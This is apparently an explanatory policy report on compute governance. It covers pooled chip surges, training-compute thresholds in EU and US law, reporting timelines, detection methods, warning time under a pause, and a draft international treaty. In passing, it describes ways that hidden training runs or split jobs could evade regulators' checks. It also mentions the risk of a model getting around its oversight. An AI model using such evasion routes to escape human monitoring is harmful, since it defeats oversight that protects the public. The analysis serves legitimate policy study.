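This could make a surge less disruptive for existing users. A cloud company could add chips to a run when demand was low and return them when it rose, instead of closing a service for months. However, each learner still needs enough closely connected chips to hold and train a full copy of the model. Rich Miller, who writes about data centres, expects methods like this to supplement giant clusters rather than replace them (*Google DiLoCo Seeks to Tap Idle Compute*, 2026), because the most communication-heavy training of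 the largest models still requires huge, purpose-built sites.

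## Would a sudden pooling of chips defeat compute-based oversight?

A sudden pooling of chips would not defeat compute-based oversight if a known company or government did it openly. The main laws in force set thresholds based on a model's total training FLOP, which is the same whether the chips are in one building or ten. But regulators could have very little time to act, because a large enough fleet can finish a frontier-scale run before the first report is due. Concealed pooling would be harder to detect, since regulators depend almost entirely on what developers tell them. Training thresholds also don't cover pooled chips used to run an existing model.

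### Rules that follow the run and rules that follow the building

The European Union's AI Act has the lower of the two main thresholds. Under the current text, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and treats it as a systemic risk, once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks (European Commission, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, 2024). A provider can contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold or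 change the threshold.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes by the developer, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

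Both thresholds are low compared with the compute a surge could supply. At 30% utilisation, about 2,000 H100e would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, and 20,000 would reach 10²⁶. Grok 4's training run used 50 times the EU threshold and five times California's. Spreading a run across several data centres does not change how much compute counts towards either threshold.

An earlier US rule, Executive Order 14110, instead set one threshold for models and another for computing clusters. The order, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report ongoing or planned training of models using more than 10²⁶ operations. It also required anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and could perform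 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,000 H100e.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent version. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* quotes its definition, which raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and did not require the machines to be in a single data centre. Several sites joined by fast fibre could therefore have counted as one cluster. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, while the rule was still a proposal.

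| Rule | Threshold | Status | What it follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP of training | In force | The run |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, including later training | In force | The run |
| Order 14110, models | 10²⁶ operations | Revoked | The run |
| Order 14110, clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second in one data centre | Revoked | The building |
| 2024 proposal, clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second on one fast network | Never in force | The network |

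For pooled hardware, a rule based on the training run is clearly better at deciding whom the law covers. But under the rule about buildings, the government learned who held large clusters before anyone started training on them, which neither the EU's nor California's threshold provides. A regulator needs that information to judge how large a surge could be.

### Would the reports arrive in time?

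A frontier-scale run passes both thresholds early. The table shows how soon a run the size of Grok 4's would cross each one at 30% utilisation.

| Hardware | Crosses 10²⁵ FLOP | Crosses 10²⁶ FLOP | Finishes at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 2 days | 19 days | 97 days |
| Colossus 1 (276,000 H100e) | 17 hours | 7 days | 35 days |
| Colossus 2 (1,475,000 H100e) | 3 hours | 32 hours | 7 days |

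As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission, counted from when the model meets the condition or from when it becomes known that it will. Anyone planning a run this large knows in advance, so the notice could arrive before training begins. If a developer waited until the model had crossed the threshold, the amount of training left when the notice was due would depend on the size of the fleet. With 100,000 H100e, about 80 days would remain, while Colossus 2 would have finished a week before the deadline.

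California does not require developers to report that a training run has started. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so this duty doesn't apply to a model the company keeps for its own use. Large developers must also send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must report critical safety incidents too, but the model would already exist by then. Those reports are due within 15 days of discovering the incident, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

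SB 53 also requires only developers that took in more than $500 million the previous year, counting their affiliates, to publish a safety framework and send the quarterly summaries. Established labs easily exceed that threshold, but a new company with rich investors and no sales would not, even if it rented a cluster as large as Colossus 1. It would still have to publish a shorter transparency report and report incidents.

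The 2024 Commerce proposal would have given more notice. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* describes quarterly reports that would have had to cover plans for the next six months. These reports would probably have revealed a surge planned a few months ahead. They would have been less useful for a sudden one, because a handover as fast as Colossus 1's and a large training run there could together take only about three months.

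### What would the pending US bills change?

The current federal arrangement is mostly voluntary. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes Executive Order 14409, under which companies may provide models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. Testing just before release gives the government no warning of the training run.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three broader proposals in Congress would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs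 and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release.

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to address a surge. It would let the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, require companies to limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is one of the main inputs, so CAISI could presumably cap how fast a developer's training fleet grew. Evaluators working inside a company would also have a good chance of noticing if it suddenly moved most of its chips to one project. The bill also includes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models, according to Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the emergency powers would start almost at once but that most other measures would take 18 months.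 At the recent rate of growth, the world's computing capacity would roughly quadruple in that time.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Trahan has since revised, would have covered the wealthy newcomer that SB 53 partly misses. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, explains that transparency and incident-reporting duties would apply to anyone who trained past the compute threshold, whatever their revenue. Heavier duties would begin at higher levels of revenue and spending, with only about five companies in the top tier. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says that a new Commerce official could raise the thresholds by rule.

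A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make federal testing mandatory for developers above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act instead defines a frontier model by what it can do, as King & Spalding note. A capability test can cover a powerful model trained with little computing power, but nobody can apply it reliably until the model exists, so it would not help a regulator anticipate a surge.

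### Would anyone notice the surge?

Compute governance assumes that large AI sites are visible. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tests that assumption by mapping sites from satellite images and permits. In September 2026, the 86 sites in its inventory held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. If about 30 million H100 equivalents were running then, roughly 17 million were outside the inventory.

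That gap is less alarming than it sounds, because many of the missing chips are probably in ordinary cloud regions and smaller data centres that their owners have no reason to hide. Governments, unlike outside researchers, could ask those owners for a list of their chips. The sites already mapped are also the ones that would matter most in a surge.

A more serious difficulty, which Colossus 1 illustrated, is that a map of buildings does not show what the chips are doing. If the owner of a mapped site switched it from serving users to training, the map would look the same.

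Electricity use is another clue. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 ways of overseeing AI chips and judged that power monitoring can already detect large computing facilities. On its own, it cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often it would raise false alarms. Detection is harder at a site that already runs AI all day, because inspectors would have to look for a change in the pattern of power use rather than a new load.

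### Are the owners and their customers known?

There are few companies to watch. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train frontier models, even counting several sites together. Epoch AI's ownership figures are consistent with this.

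For a rented cluster, the cloud provider also knows who is using the chips. Ansari notes that providers already record the type of chips a customer uses, the chip-hours, the network layout and the power drawn for billing and fraud detection. A provider would also notice the size of the bill. At 30% utilisation, a 10²⁶ FLOP run takes about 47 million H100-hours, which would cost around $94 million at $2 an hour.

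Providers can often recognise training as well. In one set of tests that Ansari cites, software using signals such as power use and network traffic identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. The customers in those tests were not trying to disguise their work, and accuracy falls when a job is split between providers.

Knowing who ultimately controls a customer is harder. Know-your-customer rules, named after similar checks by banks, require providers to verify this. Order 14110 started the process of requiring these checks for foreign customers. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that work on such checks was moving too slowly. They worried about "compute structuring", in which someone divides a large job among several providers so that none sees all of it.

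Chip sellers have a similar problem. At congressional hearings in December 2026, lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through a customer, Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that he said he had not known about the diversion. Even the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power smuggled into China exceeds that of Colossus 1. Nothing suggests that the smuggled chips are in one cluster, but smuggling on this scale means that a government's list of chip owners can be wrong by a lot.

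### An open surge and a hidden one

If a surge is public, regulators can at least apply existing rules. If Anthropic had used Colossus 1 to train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, SB 53 would have applied just as it would to a model trained on Anthropic's older clusters. Neither California nor the EU could have stopped the run just because it was large, since their laws set conditions for developing and releasing models but do not limit how many chips a developer may use.

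A government-led surge would be hard to keep secret, since it would involve several companies and disrupt many of their customers. But a regulator might have little power over its own government. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and a president who ordered the surge could also tell federal agencies not to interfere. Other countries would probably be more worried than the domestic regulator, but they would have only the inspection rights that a treaty gave them.

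The easiest hidden surge to carry out would probably be one by a company using its own hardware. Checks on cloud customers would not catch it, because the company running the data centre would also be the developer. OpenAI rents most of its hardware, so the companies it rents from might notice a change, but Google could move its own chips between projects without telling any other company.

Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on developers' own figures for training compute, and that none has an independent technical way to check them or to detect training that crosses reporting boundaries. In principle, someone could combine hardware that falls below reporting limits. A regulator could still catch a false report later by comparing it with spending, electricity bills and the finished model's abilities.

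People are another source of information. A run on 100,000 chips needs many engineers, and SB 53 sets up a channel for certain employees to report concerns. A hidden surge by a new tenant would involve still more people, including the landlord's sales staff, lawyers and technicians. Users might also notice worse service, but that sign is ambiguous because providers also restrict service when demand is high.

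### A surge that runs models instead of training them

A lab that already had a strong model could use pooled chips to run many more copies of it, for example as agents working on AI research, instead of training a new one. This would be much easier to organise than a training run, since the copies can work separately. It could also begin on the day the chips became available.

*Beyond Training* compares the threshold rules in the EU and the UK with Executive Order 14110 and finds that none imposes duties based on inference. It gives the example of an ability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answered in one pass. A model trained with only 10²⁴ FLOP might reach the same ability by trying many times or reasoning for longer. A surge of chips used for inference could therefore make a model more capable without moving it closer to a training threshold.

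A few existing duties would still apply to this kind of surge. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using frontier models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. If one of these developers multiplied its internal agents tenfold, its next quarterly summary should mention any assessment of the risk. The EU's position is less clear. *Beyond Training* cites Pistillo's conclusion that the AI Act covers systems used inside a company with only narrow exceptions, but says regulators have not worked out how the Act's duties apply to inference.

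The SAFE AI Act would go further by requiring tests before internal use. Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. Lieu's bill would give a government a way to intervene after a surge had begun, if it knew about the surge and the developer cooperated.

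Cloud providers could also help, because running a model at very large scale takes about as much specialised hardware as training one. Kryś and colleagues point out that this is true even of open-weight models, which anyone can download. One customer running agents on 100,000 chips would stand out in a provider's records. Monitoring millions of small customers would be far more intrusive, since the provider might have to look at individual requests.

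### Is AI training just ordinary distributed computing?

Some sceptics think compute governance relies on a temporary stage of the technology. Splitting a job between machines, combining the results and replacing machines that fail are ordinary techniques in distributed computing, and companies use them for search engines and weather forecasts as well as for AI. If training can run on any large collection of connected computers, governments cannot treat it like uranium enrichment, which needs a special kind of plant. Kryś and colleagues add that a fully peer-to-peer network would have no obvious person to hold responsible.

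*Beyond Training* reviews two related criticisms. Sara Hooker argues that training compute has no stable relationship with risk, so a fixed threshold will target the wrong models. Alexander argues that efficient open-weight models have already made control through large cloud companies partly obsolete.

The usual reply is that a pooled cluster would still need an unusually large amount of hardware, even if the techniques are ordinary. Kryś and colleagues write that low-communication training changes how developers can use computing power but "does not imply that less of it is needed". Training over the internet is the sceptics' best example, but Covenant-72B, which was trained that way, used only about a twentieth of the compute set by the EU threshold and a two-hundredth of that set by California's. Epoch AI does accept that such networks limit what regulators can reach, because rules that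 depend on large data centres cannot cover models trained without them.

That limit could soon matter in Europe. A network 20 times as large as the one that trained Covenant-72B, running for the same time, would reach the EU threshold but would still be far too small for a frontier-scale run.

Transformer gives two more reasons to think that governments could keep track of training spread over many sites. Each site would still be too large to hide, and joining them would require conspicuous fibre construction. Both arguments are weaker for pooling than for new projects, because the buildings already exist and have an ordinary purpose, and some owners have already laid fibre between them. Transformer also warns that reinforcement learning could weaken both arguments, because it may not need large sites or new fibre.

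The sceptics are therefore wrong about today's frontier, where a dozen owners hold nearly all the suitable hardware, but they could be right about powerful models a few years behind it. How much this matters depends on how fast the computing power needed for a dangerous ability falls. If it fell to 10²⁵ FLOP, a cluster of 2,000 H100e would be enough, and far more organisations have access to one that size. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's regulatory threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, which would spare smaller developers but leave more models outside the rules.

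### Registries, location checks and shared records

A chip registry would list accelerators and their owners, and sellers and buyers would update it whenever chips changed hands. Ansari notes that some proposals for international controls include one. With about 21 million chips sold by around the end of 2025, the list would be a manageable length, but keeping it accurate would be harder. At the December hearings, Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned Huang's statement to Bloomberg that Nvidia had counted every chip it shipped to Megaspeed.

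Registries usually record ownership, so a lease like Anthropic's would not appear in one. To show a surge, a registry would also need to list the current user of each large cluster and require prompt notice when the user changed. This would mean more paperwork for cloud companies and create a central record of sensitive business information that thieves or foreign governments would want to steal.

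Location checks could show whether registered chips were still where they should be. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which answers with a digital signature, and the server measures the delay. If the answer comes back within 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 200 km, because a signal takes 2 milliseconds to travel 200 km and back through fibre. A slower answer is less informative, since network delays can make a nearby chip look distant.

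This kind of check would be useful against smuggling and help inspectors track chips being moved to a new building. It would not detect most surges, in which the chips stay where they are and only their workload changes. Operators would need to keep the signing keys secure, and governments would need trusted servers near every region they wanted to cover.

On-chip meters would be more direct because they would count a chip's operations. In one design that Ansari describes, each chip contains 10,000 small security blocks that allow only an authorised amount of computing and would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. Another design uses a separate processor in a tamper-resistant case to check everything that enters or leaves the chip, but nobody has published how much this would slow the chip down. Existing chips already count some operations, and companies could cheaply adapt those counters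 for domestic rules if operators cooperated.

None of the purpose-built meters exists as a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had them. Meanwhile, chips without meters would remain available. If the world's computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, today's chips will make up only 16% of the total in two years. If they all kept working, they would still amount to 30–40 million H100e, enough for hundreds of training runs the size of Grok 4's.

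Shared provider records could be ready sooner. Ansari rates the records as usable now and customer checks as achievable with some engineering work. Egan and Heim have proposed that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at a set fraction of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A warning at half of a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold would come after about 23 million H100-hours, which a customer using 100,000 H100s would reach in about ten days.

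If customers use several providers, the providers would have to combine their totals. Transformer suggests a government programme for this purpose. Companies might resist, because the largest cloud providers are rivals and each would learn something valuable from the others' records. Sending the totals only to a government office would reduce that problem, but customers would have to trust the office with their business plans. The scheme would also leave out hardware that developers own and run themselves. To cover that hardware, a government would need inspectors or a separate duty to report large changes in use.

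## How much warning would a pause or treaty give?

An agreement that only limited training, and left the chips ready to use, might give between a week and three months' warning of a run the size of Grok 4's. The chips would stay in buildings that already have power, cooling and fast networks, so a government that withdrew from the agreement, or secretly broke it, would have little to build before it started training. Negotiators could lengthen the warning by making the chips slower to bring back into use, or by making an attempt easier to notice.

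### Gathering time plus training time

The longest warning that rivals could get is the sum of two periods:

warning time = gathering time + training time

Gathering existing GPUs into a training cluster means taking them off other work and connecting them. Rivals who notice only when training begins lose the warning time they would have had during this preparation.

If chips take about three months to come into use, 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. The table shows how long 1% or 10% of them would need at 30% utilisation.

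| Share of the stock | H100e | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 160,000 | 61 days | 610 days |
| 10% | 1.6 million | 6 days | 61 days |

Between 30 and 40 million H100e will probably be running at the end of 2026. The same shares of that total would need about half the time or less. One per cent would match Grok 4's training compute in 24–33 days.

Ten per cent of the 2025 stock is not much more than Colossus 2 held in November 2026. The owner of a site that size might clear it of other work in days, so rivals could have little more than a week's warning. A party that spent a month gathering 160,000 chips would need about 91 days to gather them and finish training. If it gathered 1.6 million in the same month, it would need about 36. Having ten times as many chips would shorten the training by 90% but the warning by only 60%, because with large fleets most of the warning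 time is spent gathering chips.

The six-day figure is the least realistic, because a run shaped like Llama 4 Behemoth would have to finish each update in 0.2–0.8 seconds, compared with 3–13 seconds in a 100-day run. Utilisation could well fall below 30%. Breakdowns would lengthen any run. If the chips did useful work only 80% of the time, a 61-day run would take 76 days. If a 61-day run failed halfway and had to start again, it would take about three months in total.

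The developer would also need data, software, engineers and normally a long series of experiments. If spending were divided as Denain and Wu found, the whole programme would occupy 160,000 chips for 9–20 months. But a lab that had finished its experiments before the pause could skip most of this work, and would therefore give the least warning.

Better algorithms shorten the warning. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After one year, matching a model that once took 61 days to train would take about 20 days on the same hardware at the low estimate and about one day at the high estimate.

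### Why the warning can shrink during a pause

Unless an agreement also covers new chips, owners will go on installing them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how this would affect a pause between two rival countries. The follower starts six months behind the leader, and both stop improving their models while computing power keeps doubling every six months. Gan calculates how long the follower would need to reach the leader's frozen level if it secretly resumed work, and how high the monthly chance of detection would have to be to deter it.

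| Month of the pause | Time to catch up | Chance of detection needed per month | Is monitoring worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 3.2% | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 3.7% | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 4.5% | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 5.4% | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 6.7% | No |

These times are longer than the training times above because they cover a whole research programme. The detection figures come from a simple comparison of payoffs. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from a lasting pause, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds, and 1.0 from an open race. A country whose rival catches it in time also ends up in the open race. If p is the chance of that happening, cheating does not pay when:

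p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

This gives p ≥ 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%. As the follower's catch-up time falls, inspectors have fewer months to reach 32%, so they must monitor more intensively. After month 18.9, monitoring costs more than either country gains from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that point to month 31.8, while doubling it makes the agreement not worth starting. If the leader needs two months to restart its own work after an alarm, that point comes at month 10.9 instead.

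Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. A 32% chance of detection is weak protection, since about two-thirds of attempts would still succeed. The finding that warning shrinks as computing power grows is more reliable, because a secret programme with more chips needs less time. The world's computing capacity recently took nearly nine months to double, and at that rate the warning would shrink more slowly than in the model. But more equal rivals would have less time from the start. A follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

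People who write about AI policy call the chips that accumulate during a pause a compute overhang, or "dry tinder". Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that if an agreement collapsed, the race that followed would be much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had paused. How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race would have been without a pause. Speeding it up adds little risk if you think it would almost certainly have ended in disaster anyway, but much more if you put the risk at 10% because a shortage of computing power would have kept progress gradual.

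*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* adds that a failed pause can waste political support and the leaders' head start, but still considers a simple slowdown probably better than none. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a fast restart can reduce the total risk, because a lab that resumes with more chips passes through the later, dangerous stages sooner. This holds only if the pause begins early enough and danger rises no more than in proportion to the speed of progress.

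### The MIRI agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty that covers training and also, in *Article V Chip Consolidation*, the chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans, possibly for decades. They estimate that a unilateral US pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

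| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban starts at 1/500 of the compute used to train Grok 4. Covenant-72B, the largest model trained over the internet, would have fallen below that threshold but still needed written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms and training across scattered machines, because progress in either would make the limits less effective.

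Any cluster larger than 16 H100e would have to be in a declared, monitored facility within 120 days. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals, but a single server with eight B200s would exceed the threshold. Owners would keep ownership of their chips even if they had to move them.

Scher and colleagues also give a timetable for registering clusters, starting with the largest. The next table compares this timetable with how quickly each size of cluster could reach the banned amount of training compute, assuming 50% utilisation.

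| Cluster size (H100e) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Planned registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Inspectors would register clusters at all but the biggest sites by about the time the clusters could first complete a banned run. The biggest sites could complete one within hours, but intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. The timetable allows until the second year to find the smallest clusters, which is hard to reconcile with the 120-day deadline.

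If one country suspects another, it can request a challenge inspection, and the inspected country must open the site within 24 hours. In that time, 160,000 H100e at 30% utilisation could perform about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is eight times the treaty's limit but less than a sixtieth of Grok 4's training compute, so the delay matters little if the aim is to stop a frontier-scale run. A bigger weakness is that the coalition's executive council must approve each inspection unanimously. Its first members would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own sites. Both would still use their own intelligence services to look for violations.

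### What happens when a country leaves?

A country could leave the MIRI agreement by giving 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over its covered clusters and chip-making equipment, or make them permanently unusable, under the coalition's supervision. If it complied, it would have to rebuild its hardware before it could train anything large. If it kept the chips, the other members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that penalties may fail, as they did with North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons.

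Finke (2026) recommends a much shorter notice period of four months in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement buying enough chips to catch up and starting to build a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members would need to be free to resume training within that time. Four months is shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile of the 86 international agreements Finke cites.

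A short notice period protects members who fear an outsider, while a long one protects members from each other. Under Finke's version, a member that obeyed the rules until its notice ran out, then took a month to gather 160,000 chips and 61 days to train, would give about seven months' warning. Finke also points out that when an agreement expires on a fixed date, developers who expect no renewal can spend the last months preparing, so that many of them restart at once.

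### Which measures give the most time?

Warning helps only if someone can act on it. Gan cites a US government assessment of START, the American-Soviet nuclear arms treaty, that distinguished between collecting information, judging whether any cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. The measures below mostly help with collecting information and having countermeasures ready. Their ratings are rough because neither Scher and colleagues nor Barnett estimates how many days each measure would add.

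| Measure | Effect on warning time | Cost | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidating chips in monitored sites | Earlier detection | Moderate | Moderate |
| Checking workloads | Earliest detection | Moderate | High |
| Limiting links between chips and sites | Adds the time needed to rewire, probably weeks | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Powering chips down under inspection | Adds days or weeks and makes a restart obvious | Very high | Moderate |
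| Tracking new production | Shows how fast the warning is shrinking, and a cap would slow this | Low for tracking, higher for a cap | Low |

Consolidation gathers scattered chips into fewer buildings, which does not slow a restart and could speed one up. But it gives inspectors fewer places to watch and, if necessary, disable. It also makes the other checks practical, because inspectors cannot confirm what a chip is doing if they don't know where it is.

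Workload checks offer the earliest sign of a surge at a declared site. Inspectors could measure power and network traffic, watch through cameras, and rerun some declared jobs to see whether the results match. A country that wanted to break the agreement openly would first have to expel the inspectors, which would itself be a warning. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Ansari argues that AI hardware should meet a similar standard, under which tampering is possible but leaves evidence. On-chip devices that would make checks less intrusive are still years away, so the first inspectors would need continuous physical access.

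Limiting the links between small groups of chips would make it hard to train a large model across them, but the chips could still serve users. Chips within each group would have to stay well connected, because large models run on several chips at once. To restart training, the owner would have to replace much of the network, which could take weeks at a large site. DiLoCo and reinforcement learning would both weaken the limits, since they need less traffic between groups.

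It is easiest to verify that chips are powered down. Barnett treats a shutdown as a last resort for countries that don't trust any other check. The chips would still be installed, so the owner might need only days or weeks to turn them back on, but nobody could mistake a restart for ordinary business. At $2 an hour per H100e, owners of 16 million idle H100e would lose about $280 billion in rent a year, and users would lose the services that run on them.

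Tracking production would probably achieve the most for the effort, since few factories make advanced chips. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors and that the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Tracking production does nothing about chips already sold, but growth in the stock would shorten the warning. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, then after two years 1% of it could match Grok 4's training compute in about nine days instead of 61. The MIRI draft would let the council cap annual production to prevent this. Because existing chips wear out, a tight enough cap would shrink the stock and lengthen the warning over time.

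Scher and colleagues concede that their plan may leave "breakout time too short". Breakout time is the time between a country's decision to build superintelligence and its success. If governments dismantled the existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to start again. Their plan keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and relies on inspection and the threat of enforcement to make up for the shorter warning.

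### Switches held by a rival

Another group, the AI Futures Project, wants each side to be able to destroy the other's new chips. Its scenario *AI 2040* describes Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, each country could hold kill switches for data centres its rival builds after the deal. Alternatively, the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where each side could destroy the other's sites without attacking its home territory. If the deal broke down, both would lose the computing power they had added since signing it.

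This could stop a pause from ending in a faster race, but only if both sides stay calm. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before one side destroys a large part of the other's economy. The MIRI draft does have one, which allows 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects more broadly that making data centres deliberately vulnerable would not necessarily make the situation stable, and that countries such as Canada and Mongolia have interests of their own.

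### How governments could lose the option

Barnett, who also works at MIRI, asks whether governments could still impose limits if they waited until they were convinced of the danger. He lists 15 developments that could make this harder and rates how easily each could be reversed. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, including continued progress in algorithms and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. He rates six as difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips that nobody can trace and advances in training across scattered machines. The remaining four, such as a refusal to accept foreign inspectors, are political or technical problems that he thinks governments could still fix.

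Once a dangerous model existed, warning of the next training run would no longer be enough. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a few can run it. Developers also save many copies during training, and nobody has a way to prove to a rival that they have deleted them all. Inspectors would therefore have to watch inference as well, including on small clusters.

Barnett says no one can identify these points of no return in advance, so he recommends inexpensive steps now. Governments could trace existing chips, put tamper-resistant location checks in new ones, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying it. The United States and China could also start telling each other where their large data centres are. These steps would not require a pause, but they would shorten the search for chips if governments later wanted one.

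Support for starting with hardware extends beyond MIRI. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising areas for checking what developers do.

### Objections and replies

The MIRI draft would allow existing models to keep running, so hospitals and businesses would mainly lose future improvements. Barnett expects dependence on AI to grow as it becomes part of the economy and the armed forces, which would make even that loss harder to accept later. If inspectors could not trust their checks and had to turn chips off, the immediate losses would be much greater, because people could lose services they already depend on.

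Military sites are harder to monitor. Governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors into data centres that hold secrets, but exempting those sites would make it possible to hide a project there. The MIRI draft allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, though Scher and colleagues admit that unequal treatment could seem unfair. Barnett suggests that evidence from satellite images, power lines and purchase records could partly replace inspections. He also notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks on nuclear sites despite deep mistrust.

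Governments might also stockpile chips before a deal, and smuggled chips could add to the hidden stock. Epoch AI's central estimate for China is 660,000 H100e, which in a single well-connected cluster could match Grok 4's training compute in about 15 days. Optimists reply that inspectors could compare chip sales records with the declared sites. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post about the scenario, reports that the AI Futures Project expects to trace 98.5% of existing chips. The missing 1.5% of a 16-million stock would still be 240,000 H100e, which could match Grok 4's training compute in 41 days if someone could combine them. Many would probably be in small clusters, which would make combining them much harder.

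Some critics worry more about who would control the chips. Under the MIRI draft, two governments would decide which training runs may go ahead, and officials would track hardware and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people could control superintelligence. They also argue that shared control and narrow legal powers would limit the abuse.

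Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* adds that Plan A's rules mainly concern specialised chips costing around $40,000 each, so nobody would need a licence for a phone or laptop. But if algorithms improved enough for consumer hardware to train a dangerous model, a treaty based on large clusters would fail unless governments monitored personal computers too. Scher and colleagues consider such monitoring morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, which is one reason they favour restricting research.

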